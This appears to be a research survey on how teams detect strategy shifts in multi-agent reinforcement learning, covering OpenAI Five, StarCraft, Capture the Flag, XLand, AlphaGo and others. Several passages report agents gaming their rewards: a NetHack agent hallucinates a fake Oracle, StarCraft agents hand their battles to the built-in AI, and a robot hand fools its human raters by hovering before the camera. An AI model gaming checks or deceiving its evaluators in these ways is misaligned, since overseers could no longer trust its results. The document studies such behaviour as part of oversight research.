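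Throughout the run, a separate group of computers downloaded the latest version of the agent and tested it against reference agents of similar strength with fixed ratings. After 750 games, the program logged a TrueSkill rating and moved on to the newest version. This took about two hours, or 0.05% of the training time, so a sudden change in strength could have appeared on the curve within hours. For the published results, Berner and colleagues used 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. Their ratings ranged from 0, for an agent that played at random, to 254, for the version that beat the world champions. A lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games.

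The published curve differs from the one the staff watched. During the project they kept adding stronger reference agents as OpenAI Five outgrew the old ones, and they later recalculated the ratings with a single set. They also tested every version in the final edition of the game, which put older versions at a disadvantage because they had trained on earlier editions. The curve bends upwards late in the run, around the time of a major game update and the introduction of a new action that let heroes pay to return from the dead. Berner and colleagues believe the older versions' disadvantage contributed to the bend, and the bend probably does not reflect a strategy shift.

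OpenAI Five's training program also kept something close to an ancestor table, at almost no extra cost. Every past version in the opponent pool had a quality score q, and the program chose opponents with probability proportional to e^q. Whenever the current agent beat past version i, the program lowered that version's score by

0.01 / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions and pᵢ the probability of choosing version i. Old versions that had become easy to beat therefore gradually disappeared from training. Berner and colleagues read a steep drop in the scores of older versions as evidence that the agent had found strategies to defeat them. They plot the scores at several points early in training, but they do not report that anybody discovered a particular strategy this way.

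### Who noticed the changes in play

OpenAI's 2018 account gives a rough order in which strategies appeared. The heroes wandered aimlessly at first. Within hours they were splitting up among the lanes and collecting gold. After several days they were stealing the other team's bonuses and moving around the map to gain an advantage, and later they learned to attack as a group of five. The account omits how anyone found this out, so the grade is "not reported". The descriptions could not have come from a rating curve, but the staff might have used recorded games or logged statistics.

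Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five's style is "difficult to analyze rigorously", and their description of later changes draws on comments from its human opponents. Early versions preferred large group fights to saving up resources, and either won in under 20 minutes or lost a long game. Later versions gave more of the resources to their strongest heroes and avoided fights when they were behind. The grade for human opponents is "inferred" because staff may have seen the same changes earlier without writing them down.

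In another case, the staff do say they noticed. At some stage the agents began to gather all five heroes in one lane and fight anybody who came along, which helped in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. In response, the team assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment suggested that the penalty had been unnecessary. OpenAI's post of 25 June 2018, five days before the ten-month run began, already describes the lane assignments, so the team must have noticed the habit in an earlier run. They don't say what they were looking at, but they were most likely watching games (graded "inferred").

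Good players walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so that the fighting starts closer to their own tower. OpenAI had used a special reward to train its one-on-one bot to do this. A team member then left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, to see how much more its performance would improve. He was surprised to find that it had learned to block creeps without any such reward. A rating could have measured the improvement he was interested in, but he was surprised by a behaviour. He presumably saw it in a game, so this case is also "inferred". He may not have noticed it until the end of his holiday.

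The clearest accounts concern the one-on-one bot, in the week of a major tournament in August 2017. At about one o'clock on the Wednesday, the team tested the latest version and saw it lose a lot of health early in the game. They considered going back to an older version, but then noticed that the new one played superbly after the opening. They realised that it was using the early loss of health to bait other bots into attacking. With more self-play, the bot learned to counter the trick. In the meantime, the team used Monday's version for the opening and the new one for the rest of the game, and finished combining them twenty minutes before a professional arrived to play. This case is classed as "stated", and the team noticed the shift by watching the bot play. OpenAI called the graph of the bot's TrueSkill rating over the whole project "surprisingly linear".

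On the Thursday, the professional player SumaiL pointed out that the bot had learned to cast certain attacks while out of its opponent's sight. In Dota 2, a player who carries a magic wand gains a charge whenever a visible enemy uses an ability nearby, and can later spend the charges to restore health. By staying hidden, the bot kept its opponents from gaining those charges. OpenAI's staff didn't know this rule, so they had no reason to log anything that would have revealed the trick. The grade is again "stated", and the means was a human opponent. Training before the match had raised the bot's rating by two points, but it is unclear from the account whether the hidden attacks contributed.

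### Changes that a falling rating may have revealed

The staff did use ratings to detect problems when they changed the game. Once, they let the agent decide when to pay for a hero's return, which a fixed script had decided until then. The agent chose badly at first and began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused the action, and its skill dropped. From then on, the staff introduced such changes in a slowly growing share of games. If TrueSkill fell, they went back and increased the share more slowly. They may well have first noticed the change in strategy through the rating, which makes this case "inferred", but they were already looking for problems because they had just changed the game.

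Rerun, a second training run that OpenAI started in 2019 to check its methods, provides the best candidate for a shift that a curve revealed without such a warning. The shift involved Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that an enemy can pick up when its owner dies. As the agents began to use it, the staff "noted a decrease in episodic reward and TrueSkill". When they repeated the experiment without the weapon, TrueSkill kept rising. Berner and colleagues suggest that the weapon made rewards too variable for the agents to learn to predict reliably.

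The fall in reward is odd because the program made rewards zero-sum. The staff may have measured reward in games against older versions or reference agents, or before the subtraction, but the paper doesn't include this detail. It is also unclear from the wording whether the falling curves led the staff to the weapon or they already knew the agents were using it, so the grade is "inferred".

It may not have been a strategy shift. A script chose which items the heroes bought, so the agents may have started using the weapon only because they had become rich enough for the script to buy it. Berner and colleagues give neither the date of the fall nor its length, so there is no way to judge how abrupt it was. Neither they nor OpenAI's posts about Dota 2 describe a case where a rise in reward or rating led someone to notice a new strategy.

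## People watching games

OpenAI's staff most likely noticed box surfing and several habits of the Dota 2 agents by watching games. Viewers can spot a feint or a trap that nobody had thought to log, but they see only a tiny share of the games, may look at the wrong time, and may not understand what they see.

### How many games to watch

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of games, and a viewer picks n games at random. Each game lacks the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and all n lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

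1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. The last column of the table gives the viewing time for Dota 2, at 45 minutes a game.

| Share of games with the behaviour | Games needed for a 95% chance | Hours of Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 22 |
| 1% | about 300 | 225 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 2,250 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 22,500 |

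Watching the games in the bottom row day and night would take more than two and a half years. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents played 30,000 games in under half a minute.

A strategy is much easier to spot once it has spread. When the burglars come over the roof in 80% of games, watching two games gives a 96% chance of seeing it. Even at the start of the shift, when they do so in 8% of games, watching 36 gives a 95% chance. Dharna and colleagues argue that manual inspection cannot keep up with the exploits that more capable models may discover. The arithmetic supports this for rare behaviours, but not for a strategy that has taken over most games.

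How soon a team notices a common behaviour depends mainly on when somebody next watches. Suppose a team has time for 60 games a day. If it watches them all in one session, a shift goes unseen for 12 hours on average. If it watches five games every two hours, the average delay is one hour, because five games will almost certainly include the behaviour. Spreading the games out doesn't make rare behaviours harder to catch. One that occurs in 1% of games has a 45% chance of appearing in the day's 60, however the team divides them.

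Failing to see a behaviour in a small sample of games is weak evidence that it doesn't occur. A viewer who watches 20 random games has a 5% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 14% of all games.

Viewers can find a rare trick sooner by choosing which games to watch than by picking them at random. Suppose a trick occurs in one game in 10,000 overall, but in one in 20 of the games with the most lopsided scores. Watching 59 of those lopsided games gives a 95% chance of seeing it. This works only if the trick affects the score.

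### Scores that led people to look

In one case that Dharna and colleagues collected, researchers did turn to recorded games because of a score. An agent learning alone in the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It succeeded in 40% of games, where earlier methods had often failed. When the researchers analysed the recordings, they found that the agent never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster change its appearance at random. Eventually a monster beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program counted this as success. The grade is "stated", with a suspiciously good score as the prompt and recorded games as the means.

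Researchers may also neglect to watch games because the score is rising. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier on a team. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments rewards were rising and the team thought training was progressing as planned. "Once we looked at the behaviors," he recalled, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over the soldiers and fought the battle competently. The team fixed this by changing how the environment handled its boundary.

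This is the clearest multi-agent case in the collection, and it is also "stated". The reward curve correctly showed that the team of agents was winning more battles, but not which agents were fighting. Foerster doesn't mention whether the researchers watched live games or recordings, whether training was still running, or how long the rewards had been rising before anyone looked.

Agents found a second exploit in the same battles. The designers had rewarded them for damaging enemy soldiers, including their shields, and the shields of one StarCraft race grow back. The agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the challenge, describes the behaviour but not how it was discovered, so the grade is "not reported". Somebody may have seen it in a game, but a damage total higher than the enemy's starting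 health and shields would also have revealed it.

A training method called PAIRED went wrong in a way that is hard to see on a screen. A learner called the adversary designs tasks for two other agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary and the antagonist earn more when the antagonist outscores the protagonist, which is supposed to produce tasks that are hard but possible. When the researchers tried this on simulated robots, with an adversary that could change a joint's resistance mid-episode, training did not work. The adversary appeared to be telling the two agents apart and applying much stronger forces to the protagonist, but the researchers never fully worked out how it did so. The failure of training was probably the first sign, but they don't describe what they examined next or whether a run was still going, so this case is also "not reported". A video would show a robot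 struggling, but not the resistance in its joints unless somebody had added that to the picture.

Dharna and colleagues collected these accounts by asking fellow researchers for stories in which AI had surprised its creators. The collection includes only things that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't show how often viewers miss a shift. Some of those who replied were also recalling events from years earlier.

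### Wrestlers and penalty takers

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) describes four contests between simulated bodies shaped like humans or four-legged ants. In sumo, each wrestler tried to knock the other over or push it out of the ring. In another contest, one agent took a penalty kick and the other kept goal. Agents gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. During roughly the first 10–15% of training, they also earned points for basic skills such as standing and moving towards the ball, but these points gradually shrank to zero.

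The humanoid wrestlers learned a steady fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one wrestler charged and the other tried to fool it by stepping aside at the edge of the ring. In a penalty-kick game, the kicker darted left and right near the ball to mislead the goalkeeper. In a third game, a blocker raised its hand to stop a runner, and the runner eventually learned to duck.

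Bansal and colleagues report observing these behaviors and refer readers to videos. They don't say when in the run the changes appeared, so we can't tell whether any of them was abrupt. They also don't say who first saw a feint or whether training was still running at the time. They probably noticed the behaviors by watching, because none of the rewards and win rates they describe could identify a feint. The grade is therefore "inferred".

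Somebody seems to have been watching the games well before the paper was written. The goalkeeper earned an extra 500 points for a save in which it touched the ball, and another 500 if it was still on its feet at the end. Bansal and colleagues explain that these bonuses made its defending look more realistic, so they must have compared how goalkeepers looked with and without them, at least between training runs.

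Agents that the team rewarded for basic skills throughout training lost clearly to agents whose rewards had come to depend on results. Win rates over 800 games measured the difference, and videos helped explain it. The losing wrestlers just stood up and moved to the middle of the ring, and the losing penalty taker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. The team also noticed that win rates swung back and forth in very long runs as the agents adapted to one another and changed strategy. Each swing would have been a good time to watch a few games, but the paper doesn't match particular swings to particular strategies.

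The sidestepping wrestler and the head-butting wrestlers came from separate runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. This matters to anyone who uses a small trial run to predict what a larger one will do. If a strategy appears in a quarter of runs, a single run has a 75% chance of never producing it, and watching more games from that run doesn't help. It takes 11 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the strategy.

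### Strategies that experts recognised after training

Some strategies became known only when experts encountered the finished system. The behaviour had formed during training, perhaps weeks earlier, but either nobody had seen it or nobody had understood its importance.

An early example comes from backgammon, a dice game in which two players race their pieces. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game through self-play. Versions that started with no knowledge of good play developed elementary tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces, within the first few thousand games, and subtler ideas after several tens of thousands. Tesauro doesn't explain how he established this order.

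TD-Gammon's best-known preference was for splitting its two rearmost pieces on the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Experts used the 1 to "slot", which means moving a piece to a valuable point where the opponent could easily hit it. The former world champion Bill Robertie played against the program in late 1991, and in 1992 he published an article that included its analysis of both moves. For this analysis, the program played each position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compared the average results. A few leading players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting had almost disappeared from competition. Tesauro doesn't say whether he or Robertie spotted the preference first, or when in training it arose, so this report lists the first notice as "not reported".

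The opening was probably less new than this account suggests. *Woolsey-Bagai Match*, the two players' notes on a match between them, includes Bagai's remark that splitting was the traditional play, slotting was the fashion in the 1970s and 80s, and splitting was the fashion again in the 90s. If so, TD-Gammon helped to revive an old strategy. In an online discussion, Woolsey (1995), one of the world's leading players, credited the new ideas about openings to analysis by three programs, including TD-Gammon. He also warned against accepting such analysis without question. A program that plays badly in the positions that tend to follow a failed slot will lose too many of them, so it will rate slotting too low.

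Tesauro gives another position in which a viewer could easily have taken the program's play for a blunder. In the final of a 1988 tournament, the highest-rated player in the world rolled double four and made the obvious move, and three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended playing two of the fours differently, in a way that Tesauro says traditional thinking would reject. The commentators would probably have called this play an error, but TD-Gammon's own analysis rated it nearly a tenth of a point better than the obvious move.

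Spectators saw something close to an abrupt strategy shift in 2016, when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above an opposing one, a move called a shoulder hit. Players learn from childhood to use it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Although the move turned out to be brilliant, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that Go players were so shocked that they thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake.

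At first, DeepMind's own staff understood the move little better. Marc Lanctot, who had helped to build AlphaGo and was watching from London, told Dharna and colleagues that everybody in the room knew something unexpected had happened, but many could not explain it. They spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. The surprise is "stated", and it came from watching a game, long after the training that had produced the move. Neither account gives the point in training when the preference for the move appeared, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences, or mentions whether anyone had seen similar moves in AlphaGo's games against itself.

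Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017, is evidence only about how people recognize unusual play, because nobody has reported that its strategy changed at a particular moment in a training run. It used no neural network, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as if it did. It was known for overbetting. With $100 in the pot, a human professional might bet between $25 and $100, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000.

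Noam Brown, one of Libratus's creators, said in an interview that strong players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. The same bet can be a blunder or a strong play depending on how often a player makes it and with which hands, so a viewer can't judge it from one game. When Brown saw experts agonise for minutes over a decision, he knew that Libratus was playing well. The professionals lost even though, at the end of each day, they received a log of every hand Libratus had held.

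### Three experts and one agent

The best evidence on recognition comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. In no-press, or gunboat, Diplomacy, players cannot talk and must signal their intentions through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human habits. Two versions entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Among participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating and Diplodocus-Low third.

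Despite the penalty, Diplodocus adopted plans that experienced players avoid. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with the company behind Diplodocus, told Dharna and colleagues that the agent played Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets. Fleets do little to defend Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking from the west. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a Germany with mostly fleets was no threat to them. Zijlstra saw this in games against the trained agent, so it is another case of a strategy being noticed late. When the habit arose in training and whether anybody at the company saw it there are both "not reported".

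Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three experts to judge four agents from anonymised tournament games. Each expert received seven games per agent, one for each power on the map, and no two experts saw the same games. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another "very strong". The third called it "very weak" and used the same words for DORA, an older agent that finished 32nd.

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% of the points over its 50 games, where an even share is about 14%. Its results varied so much that an average over seven games would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so the third expert may have happened to see bad games. But this expert complained about the agent's style, saying that it kept abandoning its own position "to pursue questionable adventures". Zijlstra admired much the same habit. In one game he describes, Diplodocus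 gave up all of England, later fought its way back, and finished in an extremely strong position. He has since begun to copy a milder form of the strategy, heading for safe areas instead of defending his home centres.

With seven games per agent, each expert also saw each version play Germany only once. None of them mentioned a German fleet strategy in their published comments.

If a viewer recognises a behaviour only some of the time, with probability r, p in the formula becomes pr. An expert who takes a new strategy for a mistake four times out of five therefore needs to watch five times as many games, or about 1,500 for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each viewing is an independent chance to recognise the behaviour. If the expert is sure that abandoning England is a mistake, r is zero, and watching more games won't help the expert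 recognise the strategy unless the expert also sees the results.

Whether viewers recognize a strategy also depends on what they have read. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. In 2018 Foerster and others reported that agents trained with a method called LOLA had learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other player betrays. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, found a way to extort their opponents that theorists had described only about ten years earlier. The researchers don't describe how they identified either strategy. They may have read it from the agents' choices, because a strategy that reacts only to the previous round can be described by five probabilities. Before the theorists' work, someone looking at the M-FOS agents' probabilities would have had no name for the extortion strategy.

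Agents can even learn to fool the people watching them. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that looked more like grasping an object. Their choices determined the hand's reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers haven't said how they discovered this, but they fixed it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A visual cue might also have helped in StarCraft, where coloured markers showing which program controlled each soldier would have revealed the handover in the first game anyone watched.

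## Counts of behaviour logged during training

A person can watch a few dozen games a day, but a program can check every game for a specified behaviour. Papers rarely make clear whether the researchers specified the behaviour before or after seeing the agents do it.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

A researcher names a behaviour, writes a rule that detects it in the game's data, and plots how often the rule applies as training goes on. For the burglars, the rule might count any game in which a burglar is inside the house a second after being more than three metres above the ground. This rule would also count burglars who climb in through an upstairs window, and it would miss those who cross the roof of a low extension.

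Such errors matter most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a fraction p of games, and the rule catches a fraction s of those games but also applies by mistake in a fraction f of the others. The logged frequency is then

s p + f (1 − p).

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the log reports roof use in 2% of games when no burglar uses the roof, 2.9% when burglars use it in 1% of games, and 72% when they use it in 80%. The strategy would be obvious once it had spread, but its first appearance would look much like the usual errors.

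An accurate count can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the log records how far each guard travels. At first a guard walks four 100-metre laps of the house. Later the guard chases a burglar 200 metres down the road and walks back. Both routes cover 400 metres, so the log shows no change. Recording the distance between start and finish wouldn't help, because both routes end where they began. Average distance from the house would distinguish the two strategies, but someone would have to suspect that guards might leave the house to think of recording it. The box counts in hide-and-seek had a similar weakness, since riding a box and pushing it both counted as movement.

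The counts also depend on the choice of opponents. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents called Pink and Green learned by playing each other. Pink kept winning about half of these games, but between episodes 8,000 and 12,000 the win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%, because each agent had specialised in beating the other. Counting behaviour in games against fixed opponents isolates the agent's own changes, but may miss habits that only its current opponents provoke.

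### Which came first, the counter or the behaviour

As with the burglars' door openings, a graph in a paper doesn't show whether researchers noticed the shift from the count. A team that keeps recordings or checkpoints can apply a new counting rule to old agents, so the counter may even be newer than the behaviour. The resulting curve looks the same as one logged from the first day.

A counter written after somebody has noticed a new behaviour can date the behaviour and measure its spread, but it only confirms the shift. To notice the shift with a counter, the team would have needed to write it before anybody knew about the behaviour, run it during training and look at the results. The date on the logging code would usually show whether the counter came first, but papers don't normally give it.

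### Capture the Flag

In the video game Capture the Flag, a player scores by carrying the flag from the opposing team's base to their own, provided their own flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 DeepMind agents trained with and against one another in teams of two. Each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games on maps that changed from game to game.

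The team divides this training into three phases and tracks three behaviours across them. Agents learned early to camp in the opponents' base, waiting for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later post, explains that agents stopped following teammates as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way.

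The agents' Elo rating rose steadily during the same period, passing that of average human players at about 100,000 games and strong ones at about 180,000. The rating did not show that agents had picked up a habit and dropped it. The paper places the rise and fall of following "midway through training" but gives no game counts for the start or end of either, so there is no good reason to call them abrupt.

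The researchers counted behaviours such as following a teammate without writing rules to detect them. For each agent they analysed, they recorded 1,000 games of two copies of the agent against two scripted opponents. They cut the games into two-second clips of 30 steps and described each step by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a teammate was visible, what kind of room the agent was in, and who held each flag. A neural network learned to compress each clip into 128 numbers and approximately rebuild the clip from them. A second program sorted 400,000 of these compressed clips into 32 groups. Many of the groups matched behaviours that people recognise, and the researchers counted the clips in each group to measure how often it occurred.

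The 56 facts came from the game itself, although Omidshafiei and colleagues describe this as an analysis of neuron activations. Jaderberg and colleagues separately examined what the network's activity encoded about the game. After about 45,000 games, they could use the combined activity of many neurons to determine facts such as whether a teammate held the flag. By about 200,000 games, they could do this with a single neuron.

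Sorting clips into groups removes the need to name a behaviour in advance, but somebody still chooses the facts used to sort them and can leave out something important. Two professional games testers played against a pair of agents on one fixed map and drew maps of the agents' preferred routes. After six hours they could win consistently by avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time, even after twelve hours of practice. The 56 facts include the type of room and rough distances to the bases, but not the agent's position on the map, so the groups probably would not have shown a preferred route.

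The program built these counters from recordings of the behaviour, so they could not have existed before it. In the 2019 post, the team says it used this analysis "to discover" that agents followed teammates and camped in the opponents' base. How the team noticed these two behaviours is therefore "stated", although somebody presumably watched clips from each group to name it. It is only "inferred" that the team used the frequency curves to notice that agents began following teammates less.

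Some counters existed beforehand. The game awards points for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, but following a teammate triggers none of them. During training, a program also adjusted each agent's reward for each event. It gradually reduced the reward for picking up the opponents' flag and doubled both the reward for tagging and the penalty when opponents captured a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues link the larger penalty to the return of home defence. Someone watching these settings during training might have guessed that the agents were turning to defence, but would have needed to check some games to be sure.

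### Humanoid football

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained DeepMind's humanoid players first to imitate recorded human movements and then to perform drills such as dribbling and shooting. In the last stage, populations of 16 agents played two-against-two matches among themselves for 80 billion steps, which took six weeks.

The researchers counted behaviour in matches against 13 fixed opponents that took no part in training. For each of 16 points in training, they report averages for the three best agents in a population, each of which played 100 matches of 90 seconds. A pass is two consecutive touches by teammates, and pass frequency is the share of all touches that are passes of at least five metres. To measure whether both players chase the ball, they define division of labour as

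1 − (share of time both teammates are within 2 m of the ball) / (share of time at least one is).

If at least one player is near the ball 60% of the time and both are near it 9% of the time, the result is 1 − 0.09/0.60 = 0.85.

Division of labour fell during roughly the first 24 hours, as both players learned to run after the ball. It began to rise after about 1.5 billion steps, less than 2% of the run. Liu and colleagues call this a "phase shift" from individual to coordinated play.

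| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | falling for about a day | over 0.85 |
| Share of passes that travel at least 10 m | under 20% after a day | about 40% |
| Ball's influence on a player's actions, relative to a teammate's | 40 times as large after 5 hours | less than 5 times as large |
| Ball's influence, relative to an opponent's | 700 times as large after 5 hours | about 10 times as large |
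| Score on a passing test | below 50% | 60% |

The researchers measured influence by moving one object to a random place on the pitch and calculating how much the player's probabilities of choosing each action changed. In the passing test, a player deep in its own half had a teammate on one wing and two defenders in the middle. It scored 1 for kicking the ball forwards to the teammate's side, 0 for kicking it forwards to the other side, and 0.5 if it kicked backwards or a defender reached the ball first. A player who ignored the teammate would therefore average about 50%. The final score of 60% is a modest preference for passing, and even at the end only 6% of touches were passes.

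By the measure used here, the move towards teamwork was a gradual shift that began with a sharp change of direction early in the run. Long passes kept becoming more frequent for at least two weeks, a third of the run, and teammates began to spread out slightly more only after the first week. The counts could have missed faster changes later. Sixteen evenly spaced measurements would have been five billion steps apart, too far to show a turn at 1.5 billion, so the team must have measured more often at the beginning. That leaves perhaps a dozen for the remaining weeks, about one every three days.

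Ratios such as pass frequency can rise without any more passing. If a team makes six passes in 100 touches and then learns to dribble with fewer touches, it might make the same six passes in 60 touches, which raises pass frequency from 6% to 10%. Liu and colleagues also counted long passes per match, which avoids this problem.

Their most elaborate measure, called off-ball scoring opportunity, comes from the analysis of human football. For each place on the pitch, it multiplies the probability that the ball goes there, the probability that the receiver controls it, and the probability of scoring from there. The team recalculated the players' typical running speed at every measurement, so faster running alone could raise the result by letting receivers reach more of the pitch. But speed improved mainly during the first day, and the measure kept rising long afterwards, so most of the rise probably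 reflects better passing and positioning.

Some of these counts would have hidden how other agents in the same study learned to move. Without training drills, players in two runs crossed the pitch by rolling on the floor, and players in a third run fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. The speed count shows only that a rolling player is slow. The ball control count records which team has the player closest to the ball, so a team counts as having control when its player is lying on the ball. Liu and colleagues also measured how often players were upright, which would have revealed the rolling.

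Most of these counters clearly use ideas that predate the agents, because passing and possession are standard measures in human football. The origin of the division of labour measure is less certain. The researchers designed it themselves, perhaps after watching two players chase one ball, and they had already worked with simpler simulated footballers. The paper says they collected statistics at regular intervals during training, but not whether anybody looked at them before it ended. How the team first noticed the shift to teamwork is therefore "not reported", as a person could have seen it either in the counts or in a few minutes of play.

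### XLand

XLand is a simulated world in which DeepMind's agents played a huge variety of automatically generated games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained five generations of agents, each partly against agents from earlier generations. They saved 13 checkpoints of the last generation, one every 10 billion steps, and matched each checkpoint against itself and all the others. For hide-and-seek, each of the 169 pairings played one game in each of 1,000 worlds. Watching all of these two-minute games would take 235 days.

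For hide-and-seek, Stooke and colleagues worked out which checkpoints each side should choose if the other side also chose well. At first, the best hider was always the newest checkpoint, while the best seeker remained the oldest. Later, the best seeker kept changing while the best hider stayed the same. This pattern reversed several times, which suggests that hiding and seeking improved in turns. The agents had never trained on hide-and-seek or against these checkpoints, so the researchers think the agents learned these skills in other games.

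The researchers described how agents from the last two generations played, since the results showed only which role was improving. The older hider moved somewhat randomly, while the newer one ran away from the seeker, often up a ramp and round to the far side of a platform. The older seeker stood still once it saw the hider, while the newer one followed it. The team probably noticed these differences by watching games, so the grade is "inferred".

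None of this can show whether a shift was abrupt, because neighbouring checkpoints are about 8% of the generation's training apart. The hiders' response to ramps in OpenAI's game took about 2% of that training run, and a change that quick could easily begin and end between two checkpoints.

In another test, Stooke and colleagues wrote that they expected agents to learn to avoid conflict, and built a game to check. One player could put either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other needed the yellow sphere on a grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the first player's only reason to prefer purple was to avoid getting in the other's way. When playing copies of themselves, later checkpoints chose purple more often than earlier ones did, although this did not earn them more reward on average. This is the clearest case here of a counter designed before anybody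 knew about the behaviour. Its grade is "stated". But the team ran the counter on saved checkpoints, so they could not have used it to notice the behaviour while those checkpoints were training.

The last test was based on Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one tries to dominate, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both try, neither gets anything. Agents playing copies of themselves cooperated more as training went on, but tended to dominate checkpoints from very early in training. The paper's text gives the direction of both trends but not their size. It describes cooperation as growing "over time", which suggests a gradual change. The researchers most likely found both trends through the test itself, so the grade is "inferred".

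The rise in cooperation is weaker evidence of a change in strategy than it may seem. In the XLand version, the payoff of 2 means that a dominating player has two ways to satisfy its goal. An agent can earn at most 1 per step whichever way it plays, so it doesn't give up a larger reward by cooperating. The cooperative option also requires the other player to be looking at a yellow pyramid, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner. If so, the share of cooperative play could rise because both players became more competent, even if neither became more willing to cooperate.

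### Counters in work from 2025 and 2026

In newer studies, researchers still often write their counters after seeing the behaviour. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes attackers and defenders that trained against each other for 500 episodes in each of 100 runs. The researchers defined four signature behaviours and counted them. The trained attackers used two of these, Tandem and Flanking, in over 98% and over 94% of episodes. The stated purpose of the counts was to "ground our observations", which suggests that somebody had already seen the strategies, probably in recorded games, and that the counters confirmed them. The grade for watching is therefore "inferred". The researchers also applied their rules to agents that acted at random. This gives only a rough estimate of f in the formula above, because skilled agents may trigger a rule by accident in different ways from random ones.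 The counts compare trained agents with random ones, so they don't show when the strategies appeared or how quickly.

*ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of simulated badminton players, warns that a simple measure such as average shot speed can level off while tactics are still changing. The study therefore tested saved checkpoints both in matches and in controlled situations, partly to find out whether players moved back into position after a shot for tactical reasons or only out of habit. Counting how often players return to the middle of the court would not distinguish the two, because the count would be the same in both cases.

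Counting successes can hide even more. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) describes teams trained in a StarCraft battle with only a goal to reach. By 2 million steps, the agents had tried several distinct strategies without reaching the goal once, so a log of successful games would have shown zero up to that point. The researchers say they saw the strategies by visualising the agents' play at various points in training, so the grade is "stated".

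## Tests of saved checkpoints in chess and Go

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2021 DeepMind study, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through self-play, for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. This gave them a much finer record than XLand's checkpoints, which were too far apart to show whether a shift was abrupt. The researchers tested the saved networks in two ways. They read off which moves a network preferred in a fixed position, and they used probing, which checks whether a simple model can recover a human concept, such as king safety, from the network's internal activity.

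### Preferences in a fixed position

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to look several moves ahead, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

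Reading the network's probabilities for one position takes a single calculation, so researchers can track how a preference changes during training without playing any games. To do the same with the burglars, they would load each checkpoint, put a burglar in front of the same house on the same evening, and read the probability that it climbs instead of trying the door.

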